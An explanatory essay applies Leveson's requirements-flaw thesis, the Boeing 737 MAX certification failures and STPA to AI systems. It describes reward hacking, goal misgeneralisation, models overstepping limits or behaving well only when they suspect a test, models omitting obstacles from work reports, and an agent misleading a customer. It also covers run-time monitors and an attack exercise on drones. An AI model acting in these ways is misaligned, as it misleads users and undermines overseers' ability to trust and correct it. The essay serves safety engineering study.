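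The software converted the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit number, which can be no larger than 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value could never exceed that limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and the number overflowed. The programme's engineers had planned only for random hardware faults, so they had designed each guidance computer to shut down when such an error occurred and leave the work to the other. Both computers received the same number and shut down.

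The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements, and Leveson found no explanation for this in the accident report. A reviewer comparing the code with the requirements would have had no reason to object. Of the three cases, this one best supports her claim, although Prokop's label is also reasonable, since an ordinary check on the size of the number would have saved the rocket.

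Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine killed four patients and injured two, by Prokop's count. If an operator entered the treatment details quickly enough, parts of the program that ran at the same time could get out of sync and cause the machine to deliver a lethal dose. Prokop classifies this as a programming error, which seems right, because coordinating those parts correctly would have prevented these overdoses.

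A defender of Leveson's claim could reply that the patients' lives should never have depended on software alone. The designers had relied on it instead of fitting a hardware interlock, a separate device that blocks the beam unless the machine is correctly set up. On this view, the missing interlock was a requirements flaw, and the coding error merely exposed it. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, overconfidence in the design also led people to discount the incidents as they occurred.

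**Mars Climate Orbiter.** NASA lost this spacecraft in September 1999, when it flew too low into the Martian atmosphere. Ground software had supplied thruster data in imperial units to navigators who expected metric ones. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so a push of 445 newtons appeared in the file as 100, and the navigators underestimated how far the thrusters were moving the craft.

Leveson reports three accounts of the mistake. The official board seems to blame the programmers, since it recommended training them to follow the interface specification. The writer James Oberg claimed that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had never specified the units. The developers said that the specification did require metric units. They had reused a program from an earlier Mars mission, in which the conversion factor of 4.45 was part of an equation and had no clear comment. The new craft had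 different-sized thrusters, so they replaced the equation with one from the thruster's manufacturer, which was in imperial units, and the conversion was lost. The acceptance test compared the result with a hand calculation that contained the same error.

If the board or the developers are right, the code violated a correct written requirement, which Leveson says she has never seen happen. Yet she includes the orbiter among the accidents that fit her claim. In response to the developers' account, she asks why other documents did not describe the calculation, or why the programmers had not consulted them.

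### Could anything count against it?

That response shows that the claim is flexible, mainly because of the word *complete*. In Prokop's example, the computers on F-22 fighters crashed when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment in 2007. Prokop doubts that somebody should have written a requirement for the software to handle the crossing, because requirements documents are in practice far less detailed than that, and suggests that realistic testing would have been a better way to find the error. If a requirement counts as missing whenever one more sentence would have prevented an accident, every accident has a missing requirement. Leveson's finding that no accident came from complete requirements would then show only that nobody writes complete requirements.

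Her category of unsafe behaviour beyond the requirements creates the same difficulty. Many bugs would fall into it, because no customer asks for the effects of a bug.

A fairer test is to determine, for each accident, whether coding the written requirements without errors would have prevented it, and separately whether better requirements would have.

| Accident | Would error-free coding have prevented it? | Would better requirements have prevented it? |
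|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander | No | Yes, by telling the software to ignore the legs' false signals |
| Ariane 5 | No | Yes, by including the new trajectory |
| Therac-25 | Yes, for the overdoses set off by fast typing | Yes, by demanding a hardware interlock |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Yes, unless Oberg is right about the units | Probably, by demanding an independent check of the data |
| Milstar | Yes | Probably, by demanding a test with the numbers used in flight |

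The question in the middle column can distinguish between accidents because its answers vary, but Leveson's "none" relies on the right-hand column, where the answers hardly vary. Her claim is therefore too strong as a statistic. The evidence supports the weaker claim that flawed or missing requirements are probably the largest single source of software accidents and that testing is poor at catching them. Her claim holds up better as advice to designers, because the checks in the right-hand column would have worked whatever mistake the programmers had made.

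### Objectives as requirements

Developers of AI models write few requirements in the traditional sense, which *Unsafe at any AUC* attributes to the assumption that machine learning is an entirely new kind of software engineering. But they do write an *objective*, a number that the training algorithm tries to make as high or as low as possible. When a model learns by trial and error, the number it learns to raise is called the *reward*. The algorithm has no other information about what the developers want, so the objective serves as a requirement, and a model can satisfy it perfectly and still do harm.

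The standard example is an algorithm, studied by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019, that American health care providers used to choose patients for extra care. The providers wanted to find the sickest patients, but the developers used the cost of each patient's care as the measure of sickness. Because of inequalities in American society, less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the algorithm systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were.

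More accurate predictions would not have helped, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that care costs $2,000 a year for each chronic condition a white patient has and $1,500 for each condition a Black patient has, and that the programme accepts anyone whose predicted cost is at least $12,000. A white patient then qualifies with six conditions, but a Black patient needs eight. A Black patient with seven conditions, whose care costs $10,500, is turned away while a healthier white patient with six is accepted. A model that predicted every cost to the dollar would produce this result, and a tester who measured only its accuracy would find no error. The developers need to change what the model predicts, for instance to the number of conditions.

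This case fits Leveson's claim better than most of the spacecraft cases. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, the developers were explicitly worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure had introduced it.

A training algorithm tries many kinds of behaviour and strengthens whichever scores best, so it tends to find cases where the reward differs from the developers' intentions. By contrast, a programmer who follows a bad written requirement produces one program, which does harm only if the wrong conditions arise. Suppose that a model learns to repair software and its reward is the share of tests that the repaired program passes. A genuine repair passes 60 per cent of the tests on average, while a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers passes 95 per cent. If the model ever tries the second approach, training will favour it, even though the program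 is useless to a customer. Developers call this *reward hacking*. They can reduce it by correcting the requirement so that the program is scored on inputs the model has not seen.

A flawed requirement doesn't determine the outcome by itself, however. The agent teams in Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis study had instructions that no software could satisfy. Yet with the more capable models, a single agent given the same instructions missed far fewer patients than a team did.

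### Goals that nobody specified

The comparison between objectives and requirements no longer holds when the objective is right but the model learns something else. For example, developers might reward a warehouse robot for every parcel it puts on the conveyor belt, which is green in every training session. Putting parcels on the belt and putting them on the green object earn identical rewards, so the robot may learn either goal, and the developers can't tell which from its perfect record. If it learned the second, it would pile parcels against a green fire exit in a warehouse with a grey belt.

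Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. It resembles faulty implementation, since the developers asked for the right behaviour and got a machine that does something else. It also fits the wording of Leveson's category of unsafe behaviour beyond the requirements, but her remedy would not apply. Rewriting the reward for parcels on the belt would not help, because both rules earn the same reward in a warehouse where the belt is always green. The developers have to vary the colours in training or put a barrier in front of the exit.

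It also differs from an ordinary coding error. An engineer can read a program line by line and compare it with the requirements. Nobody wrote the robot's rule, and nobody can yet read it reliably from the model's parameters, so the developers have to infer it from behaviour, and the variety of situations in which they watch the robot limits how accurate that inference can be.

Anthropic's tests of its Mythos models are a real example of this difficulty. Mythos 5.2 overstepped its limits about a twelfth as often as Mythos 5. If both models faced the same tasks and limits, as the comparison implies, the drop must come from a difference between the models, not from the instructions. In this sense, the fault lay in the component.

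But a model's requirements include both the reward during training and the instructions in use. Anthropic may have improved the reward between versions, in which case the older models' behaviour came from a requirements flaw in training. The lower figure also does not establish what Mythos 5.2 has learned, because the model was unusually ready to say that it suspected a test. "Stay within the limits" and "stay within the limits when this looks like a test" lead to the same score whenever the model recognises the test, just as the robot's two rules did while the belt was green. The result is good evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves better in conditions like those of the test, but weaker evidence about why.

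The same two explanations could account for OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6.2 models more often left known obstacles out of reports on their work. The people or models who scored such reports during training may have preferred the ones that sounded successful, in which case the reward was flawed. Or the scoring may have been sound and the models may have picked up the habit in some other way. Developers would address the first problem by changing the scoring and the second by changing the range of training examples. A deployer who cannot tell which explanation is right can still catch omissions by comparing each report with the log of what the model did.

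## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the certification of automated decisions

Few products go through as much safety checking as an airliner. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. By 10 March 2019, two had crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading.

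### What the software was for

The MAX is the twelfth derivative of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than those of the previous model, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up when the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was already high. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls, or loses lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface at the tail.

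The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original version of MCAS. The system moved the stabiliser to push the nose down only when the pilots were flying by hand, the wing flaps were in, and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold. Once the angle fell, it moved the stabiliser back. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the angle still appeared high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

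Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. In March 2016, Boeing managers approved extending it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect, and the maximum movement per activation rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA asked a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review the certification. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel's chairman wrote that MCAS had gone from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive".

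Hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

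### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to the left side of a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight it read about 20 degrees higher than the right sensor, and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use two cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported warnings about airspeed and altitude but did not record that he had used the switches.

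A different crew flew the aircraft the next morning as flight 610. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and they trimmed it back up. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting, and retracted them again. Over the next six minutes MCAS acted more than 20 times. The crew countered each activation, but only partly countered the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff. All 189 people on board died, and a diver died during the recovery.

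Nine days later the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual. Pilots who faced this fault were to follow the existing procedure for a "runaway" stabiliser, set the cutout switches and leave them set.

On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa. The left angle-of-attack sensor's reading soon jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly reversed the movement. He fully reversed a second MCAS movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The crew then set the cutout switches, as the manual now told them to. This also disconnected the electric trim that could have raised the nose, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before impact the flight recorder logged two brief nose-up commands, which suggests that the crew had restored the power. Five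 seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again and the aircraft dived, six minutes after takeoff. All 157 people on board died.

### Software that followed its specification

In both crashes, MCAS did what Boeing's engineers had specified. In Leveson's terms, its process model was wrong because it represented a nearly level aircraft as close to stalling. The right-hand angle-of-attack sensor contradicted that model, but the specification did not require the software to compare the readings from the two sensors.

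The case fits the pattern of flawed software requirements, although Boeing had written down the right safety constraint. Its design requirements stated that MCAS should "not interfere with dive recovery", but the detailed design did not enforce this, and the House committee found that MCAS interfered with dive recovery on both flights. A tester who fed MCAS a false reading and then checked the aircraft against the broader requirement would probably have found the fault.

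### What the safety assessment assumed

Manufacturers rate each possible malfunction by how bad its effects could be. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", meaning it might make the aircraft harder to control or add to the crew's work. The two higher ratings are "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determines how much protection a design needs. Under FAA guidance, a design is unacceptable if one failure can cause a catastrophe, so a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out relying on a single sensor.

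Boeing chose the lower rating because it expected the pilots to correct the problem. According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed that they would easily recognise the movement, could override it without exceptional skill or strength, would immediately trim away the extra force on the controls, and would follow memorised procedures. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing applied them to all its models.

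Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would respond, but simulated only the movement of the stabiliser, not the sensor fault that could cause it. A false high reading from the sensor also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggers warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differ. The crews on the accident flights therefore had to recognise the stabiliser problem amid several alarms that the pilots in the simulator did not face. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, described a gap between the assumptions used in certification and what the crews experienced.

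In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS movement in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance was based on a four-second response. In the version of MCAS that entered service, a full movement of 2.5 degrees took nine or ten seconds. A pilot who reacted after four seconds would have stopped it at about one degree, but one who took more than ten would have faced the full movement. The test result appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared it with the FAA, airlines or pilots.

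The two investigations appear to differ on what Boeing did after the 2016 redesign. According to the House committee, Boeing did not re-evaluate the system or analyse the effects of single or combined failures. The NTSB reports that pilots tried the new version in a simulator and that Boeing kept the "major" rating. Both accounts can be true if Boeing tested how the larger movement felt to a pilot but did not analyse what might trigger it or how often.

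Repeated activation was a separate danger. After a test flight in June 2016, a Boeing engineer asked whether it was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim". If, for example, each activation moves the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees and the pilot trims back 2 degrees each time, after five rounds the stabiliser is 2.5 degrees out of place, the same as after one uncorrected activation.

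### Who controlled what

Leveson's slides show the flight crew and the automation as part of a larger structure of manufacturers, airlines and the FAA. The table describes that structure for the MAX, based mostly on the House committee's findings and the international panel's review.

| Controller | What it controlled | Missing constraint | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | Boeing's designs, through rules and certificates | No rule required an analysis of how a change affects the whole aircraft | The 2016 redesign and the ten-second test |
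| Boeing's delegated engineers | Compliance with the rules, on the FAA's behalf | No duty to pass every safety concern to the FAA | An answer from outside Boeing to the concerns they raised |
| Boeing's management | The design, and what pilots learned about it | No new failure analysis after the redesign | The chief project engineer did not know that MCAS used one sensor, could repeat, or had defeated a test pilot |
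| Airlines | Maintenance and pilot training | No training on MCAS | Boeing's discovery that a sensor warning did not work |
| Pilots | The aircraft | No procedure for a false MCAS activation until November 2018 | A display showing that MCAS was acting, and on most aircraft a warning that the sensors disagreed |
| MCAS | The stabiliser | No limit on repeated activations | The second sensor's reading |

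The warning was missing because of a software fault. Every MAX was supposed to alert the crew when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the software tied this alert to an optional display, so the alert did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. Boeing found the fault in August 2017, planned to correct it in 2020, and drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. Lion Air's manual, dated a year after the discovery, still described the alert as if it worked.

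US law lets the FAA appoint a manufacturer's employees to judge on its behalf whether designs comply with the rules. In 2013 one of Boeing's appointees agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact". In 2015 one asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In 2016 one raised concerns about false readings and repeated activation, but colleagues discounted them. At least four appointees knew about the ten-second test. The House committee found no evidence that any of this reached the FAA, but concedes that not every failure to tell the agency broke a rule.

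These engineers had reasons to keep quiet. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39 per cent of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing also had money at stake, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

The FAA was also poorly placed to find the problems itself. The international panel found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX and that they knew too little about MCAS (Insurance Journal, 2019). It concluded that the FAA's "limited involvement" left the agency unable to assess Boeing's work on MCAS properly (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). The panel also wrote that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" (quoted by Reuters).

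Boeing and the FAA followed the rule for modified designs, which applies current standards to the parts that change and the parts those changes affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this approach works for separate changes but not for their cumulative effects or the demands they place on the crew. Its chairman concluded that an aircraft can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe.

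The panel reviewed the certification in about five months, and its members did not have to agree on the recommendations. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, which Republican members called "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's harsher judgements about motives deserve some caution, but many of its central facts come from Boeing's emails, minutes and test records.

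### Faulty parts, and what the crews could have done

Parts failed in these accidents, and people made mistakes. The FAA later revoked the licence of the Florida company that had refurbished the Lion Air sensor, because the company could not show that it had adequate tools, test equipment or trained staff. Photographs that the Lion Air mechanic supplied as proof of the installation showed a different aircraft. If the captain of the previous flight had written down that he used the cutout switches, the crew of flight 610 would have had an important clue.

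Investigators disagreed publicly about the Ethiopian accident. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, concentrated on MCAS and attributed the bad sensor reading to electrical faults dating from the aircraft's manufacture. The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, published objections. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause but thought that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor. Both agencies also said that the report paid too little attention to how the crew had flown the aircraft, and the NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures of the time.

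The cause of the sensor damage matters little for judging the design, because MCAS would have responded the same way to a bird strike or a wiring fault. The argument about the crew matters more. Boeing's assessment depended on pilots responding correctly almost every time, so it is not enough that a well-drilled crew might have trimmed the nose up first and then used the cutout switches.

Three crews are known to have faced the fault, and only one recovered, with the help of a third pilot. If crews responded correctly 99 times in 100, the chance of at least two failures in three attempts would be about one in 3,400. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence against the crews' reliability, because a crew that easily handled a false activation might never have come to investigators' attention. The three crews were also not a random sample of the world's pilots. Even so, the record is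 hard to reconcile with the assumption that pilots would promptly and reliably recover the aircraft.

### What changed afterwards

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and let it fly again in November 2020. In its review, the FAA (2021) listed reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and repeated MCAS commands as the second. The revised software compares both sensors, stays off if they disagree too much, and acts only once each time the angle of attack rises. Pilots must now train for it in a simulator.

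In September 2019 the NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations, which included requiring manufacturers to consider every alarm that could accompany a fault and developing validated ways to test assumptions about how pilots respond. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can act without a command from the pilot. The FAA must individually approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and manufacturers face penalties for interfering with them. Congress also set a deadline for modern crew-alerting systems in new aircraft, but in 2022 it exempted the MAX versions still awaiting certification, on condition that Boeing add other safeguards.

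Progress since then has been uneven. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the Act reported that the way Boeing was organised still made it possible to retaliate against the engineers who act for the FAA. That August the FAA issued a new rule on safety assessments, which deals mainly with hidden failures after which one more fault could cause a disaster. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years from June, so Boeing employees still do part of the FAA's work in 2026.

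### Certifying other automated decisions

According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, Boeing argued to regulators that the success of MCAS in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for the MAX. But the MAX's version differed in important ways, which Boeing did not explain to pilots. A company could make the same mistake if it assessed an AI agent that drafts refunds for a clerk to approve, then relied on that assessment after letting the agent issue refunds itself. The model would be unchanged, but the assessment would not cover what the agent could now do. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommends evaluating every change to an aircraft from the perspective of the whole system, including the flight and maintenance crews. For an AI service, that would mean a new assessment whenever the developer updates the model or the deployer widens the agent's permissions.

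The assumption that a person will catch errors also needs testing under working conditions. Suppose the agent makes one harmful refund in 1,000 and the company assumes the clerk catches 99 per cent of them. Then one refund in 100,000 is harmful and gets through. If a hurried clerk catches only 60 per cent, the figure is one in 2,500, or 40 times as many. The company could find out which catch rate is closer by slipping known errors into an ordinary day's queue, with the usual interruptions. A test in which the clerk sees one obvious error at a time would repeat the weakness of Boeing's simulator trial.

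Delegated review depends on the reviewer being able to report problems without going through the people who want approval. Boeing's appointees had a formal duty to the FAA, whereas a tester employed by an AI company usually works only for that company. A deployer therefore has even more reason to ask who else has examined the results.

The comparison breaks down when the software is a learned model. The rule that triggered MCAS fits in a sentence, and an engineer could have asked what would happen if its one input were false. A language model accepts any text and, like the warehouse robot, has no readable rule, so nobody can list the false inputs to test. Boeing could correct MCAS by adding a sensor comparison and a limit, but retraining a model to remove one fault may change its behaviour elsewhere. A deployer can still limit the authority of a model it doesn't understand, for example by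 capping the size and number of refunds.

Aircraft certifiers can also learn from a long record of similar machines. The chairman of the Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. Regulators can therefore recognise two crashes in five months as a sign that something is badly wrong. General-purpose AI models change every few months and do many kinds of work, so regulators have no comparable rate of harm for judging whether a certificate was sound.

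## Safety constraints for general-purpose AI systems

A payment system can enforce a cap on refunds without any information about the AI model requesting them. Most of what people want from an AI model is harder to turn into an enforceable limit.

### What makes a constraint usable

In the *STPA Handbook* (2018), Leveson and Thomas derive safety constraints by inverting hazards. If the hazard is that aircraft violate minimum separation, the constraint is that they must maintain it. Another constraint is that if two aircraft do come too close, someone or something must detect it and act to prevent a collision.

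Aircraft separation makes a good constraint for four reasons. It describes a state of the system, the distance between two aircraft, instead of a possible cause such as a distracted controller. Controllers can check it by radar throughout the flight. They can restore it by telling a pilot to climb or turn. And the minimum is large enough to protect the aircraft even if, for example, a pilot reacts slowly or the measured position is slightly wrong.

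Leveson and Thomas also advise against using words like "unsafe" and "unintended" in hazard descriptions. An analyst who writes that an aircraft "experiences unsafe flight" still has to work out which states are unsafe, and may miss some.

Allowing for the worst case can make a constraint much stricter. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, point out that an aircraft may be far enough from another and yet be approaching too fast to avoid a collision. Suppose the distance between them is *d*, the minimum is *D*, the closing speed is *v*, and the pilot can reduce that speed at a rate of at most *a*. In a simplified case with movement along one line, the constraint becomes:

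> d − D − v²/(2a) ≥ 0

Suppose two aircraft are 1,000 metres apart and closing at 100 metres per second, the minimum separation is 300 metres, and the deceleration *a* is 5 metres per second squared. The pilot needs 1,000 metres to stop closing but has only 700, so a monitor triggered only at 300 metres would act far too late.

### An agent that pays refunds

Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer customers and gives it a tool that pays refunds. The shop requires a manager's approval for any refund above $200. The payment tool can check the amount and look for the approval regardless of what the customer or the model has written.

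STPA's four headings produce more constraints on the same command. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives a template for each, such as "Controller X shall not provide" a command in a stated context. The table applies the templates to the refund.

| Heading | Hazardous case | Constraint | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The shop has charged a customer twice | Refund every duplicate charge | Compare payments with orders each night |
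| Given | The agent refunds $450 with no approval | No refund above $200 without approval | Payment tool |
| Wrong time or order | The refund goes out before the customer returns the goods | Refund only after the warehouse scans the parcel | Payment tool, if it can read warehouse records |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | In a product recall, the agent refunds half the buyers and stops, or goes on to people who never bought the item | Refund each buyer on the recall list once | Compare refunds with the list |

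A single refund has no duration, so the last heading applies only to a series of refunds. A series can also get around the $200 rule, because the agent could refund $450 as three payments of $150. The rule restricts each command, but the shop cares about a state, namely how much money has been paid out on one order without approval. The shop should therefore apply the limit to the total for each order. Even then, an agent that went wrong on 1,000 orders in one day could pay out $200,000, so the shop also needs a daily limit.

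The shop also wants the agent never to mislead a customer, but no tool can check a sentence for this the way the payment tool checks an amount. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a case from July in which the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap emailed a customer that a subscription would go from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24 rolls. The email should have offered 48 rolls at the new price, a rise of about 5 per cent. When the customer asked, the company's AI agent confirmed that the price per roll would more than double, and the company suspended the agent. A program that compared the agent's answer with the email would have found no conflict. To catch the error, it would have needed the correct price list.

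A company can require every price its agent quotes to match the price list, but this constraint covers only prices. An accurate statement can also mislead. "Most refunds arrive within five days" gives the wrong impression to a customer whose bank takes three weeks, and the agent may have no way of knowing which bank the customer uses.

According to *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a Canadian tribunal in Moffatt v. Air Canada held the airline liable after its chatbot gave a traveller incorrect information about bereavement fares. The ruling gives companies a reason to prevent such answers, but it doesn't give their engineers anything to measure while the chatbot is running.

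### Why general-purpose models are harder

The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list the states to avoid in systems that other companies have yet to build with it. The same model may write a school essay and change a company's database, whereas a refund agent has one job and its designers know which records it can read. Standards offer limited help because most AI-specific ones predate general-purpose models, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

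The model's output is also open-ended. An analyst could list the 81 contexts for each command to the train door, whereas a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words. Most are nonsense, but nobody could sort the rest into safe and unsafe, partly because the same string can be either. A paragraph on the largest safe dose of a painkiller helps a nurse and may endanger someone planning an overdose. Both may type the same question, and neither the model nor a filter can identify who is asking.

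*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to highly capable AI models. One hazard it identifies is that the safeguards do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy. The corresponding constraint requires the system to detect a mismatch and then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. This has the same form as the rule for aircraft that come too close, but no instrument measures the gap between a model's capabilities and its safeguards as radar measures distance. At this early stage, Leveson and Thomas deliberately leave open how a constraint will be met, so its breadth is not a mistake. But before anyone could enforce this one, somebody would have to choose the tests, the scores that count as a mismatch, and the person who can restrict the model.

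### Run-time monitors for aircraft and robots

Engineers have made more progress where the harm is physical. Hobbs and colleagues applied STPA to a planned flight test in which a neural network, trained by trial and error, would fly one aircraft into formation with another that a pilot was flying. Testing such a controller until its safety was beyond doubt might take hundreds of billions of hours. The engineers instead planned to put a separate program, a *run-time monitor*, between the network and the aircraft. The monitor receives the command *u* that the network wants and sends the aircraft the closest command that satisfies every constraint:

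> u_sent = the u that minimises ‖u_wanted − u‖², provided that every constraint holds

If the network commands a 30-degree turn and the constraints allow at most 20, the monitor reduces it to 20. If the network's command is safe, the monitor passes it on unchanged. The monitor enforces a minimum distance from the other aircraft and keeps the flight inside the test area. A second system returns control to a human pilot on board if the aircraft exceeds other limits, such as those on speed. The pilot can also take over at any time.

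This arrangement limits what the network can do even if nobody understands how the network works. But the monitor relies on position reports from the other aircraft, and many of the unsafe control actions in the analysis involve errors in those reports, such as a missing or incorrect speed. A false report would give the monitor a wrong process model, as the faulty sensor gave MCAS on the 737 MAX. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require both aircraft to check that reported values are reasonable, and the second aircraft to follow a contingency plan if they are not.

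*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), Amazon's proposal for warehouse robots, has a similar structure. It begins with constraints that a machine can check. A robot must stay further from any person than its braking distance, and must travel no faster than 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person, or 0.5 metres per second within 1 metre. The analysis found nine unsafe control actions, such as a stop command that comes too late.

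Most of the scenarios behind these constraints involve a wrong process model, and in several the robot works exactly as designed. In one, 50 robots are running on a system designed for 20, and the response delay grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds. A robot moving at 2 metres per second then travels 36 centimetres before it responds, instead of 4. In another, new lighting gradually reduces the accuracy of the robot's vision from 98.2 to 91.7 per cent over three months without triggering an alarm.

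Negri's remedy is a *safety supervisor*, a program that watches for unfamiliar inputs, slow responses and failing sensors, and slows or stops the robot when it finds them. The distance constraint allows no exceptions, but the target for detecting hazards is 98 per cent across 50,000 scenarios, which would permit 1,000 misses. The supervisor can slow a robot whose vision has clearly deteriorated, but it may not act if the robot misses a person under ordinary conditions. The figures are also only targets, and Amazon had not yet scheduled a trial with ten robots when Negri presented them in March 2026.

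### Applying STPA to harms that are harder to measure

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tested how much STPA needs to change for AI. They chose three systems that differ in what a person controls. In the Netherlands, a statistical model warns doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, and the doctors decide what to do. In Canada, researchers are developing a program that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes without a person in the loop. The third system generates images from text, and artists use it to plan videos.

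The lead author, Rismani, talked to people who knew each system before analysing it. For the image generator, this included eight interviews and a workshop of 15 people. The researchers drew nine control structures, covering data collection, model development and use. STPA needed few changes, mostly to its first step, where the researchers found it better to take losses from published lists of harms and from the people affected. The losses include injury and harm to a patient's privacy or an artist's creativity.

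The unsafe control actions fell into three groups. Some come from a controller that malfunctions, such as an insulin pump that releases too little. Others come from poor design decisions or misuse, such as a badly chosen threshold for a filter on harmful images. The rest come from poor coordination, as when developers receive the wrong safety requirements. In all three cases, feedback was missing between teams, for example between the people who collected the data and those who trained the model.

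Engineers could act on that finding without solving the problem of meaning, since a manager can check whether two teams have a way to report problems to each other. Some of the hazards are much less precise, such as a video that "disseminates false and harmful information" or a model whose output is not interpretable. Two reviewers may disagree about whether a video is harmful, whereas an insulin dose has a safe range for a given patient. None of the three systems was an agent, and the researchers don't compare their results with those of another method. They acknowledge that the analysts' values affect the outcome.

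*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes an exercise at Carnegie Mellon University that gives some idea of what such an analysis can miss. The exercise was a contest over a group of AI-controlled drones guarding a base. The defenders chose protections using STPA-Sec, a version of the method that addresses deliberate attacks. The attackers, with incomplete knowledge of the system, used the same ideas to look for ways around those protections.

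Both teams listed the same four losses, but the defenders missed one hazard the attackers identified, that a drone might become uncontrollable. The attackers devised 21 attacks. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 were at least partly successful. This was a single exercise, and some of the defences still need practical tests. Both teams used systems theory, so the exercise also cannot show whether a different method would have anticipated more attacks. Still, it is a reason not to treat a list of constraints as complete just because a careful team wrote it.

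### Limits on an agent's tools

For language-model agents, some harms that depend on what a message means can be addressed with rules about where data may go. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease that conflicts with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends the colleagues an email that reveals the appointment.

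The researchers start from what each person involved wants, such as privacy for the user and prompt notice for colleagues, and count a failure to provide it as a loss. They derive two requirements from these losses. Emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly tell everyone affected by a change.

A program can't reliably judge whether a phrase is private, so the researchers replace the requirement with a stricter one that it can check: all details of an event, and anything derived from them, must be kept from anyone who isn't attending. Each piece of data carries a label, and a program outside the model checks every tool call before it runs. The program blocks some data flows, allows others automatically, and refers doubtful ones to the user. It also requires some actions, such as one email to each attendee after every change, to cover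 cases where the agent doesn't issue a necessary command.

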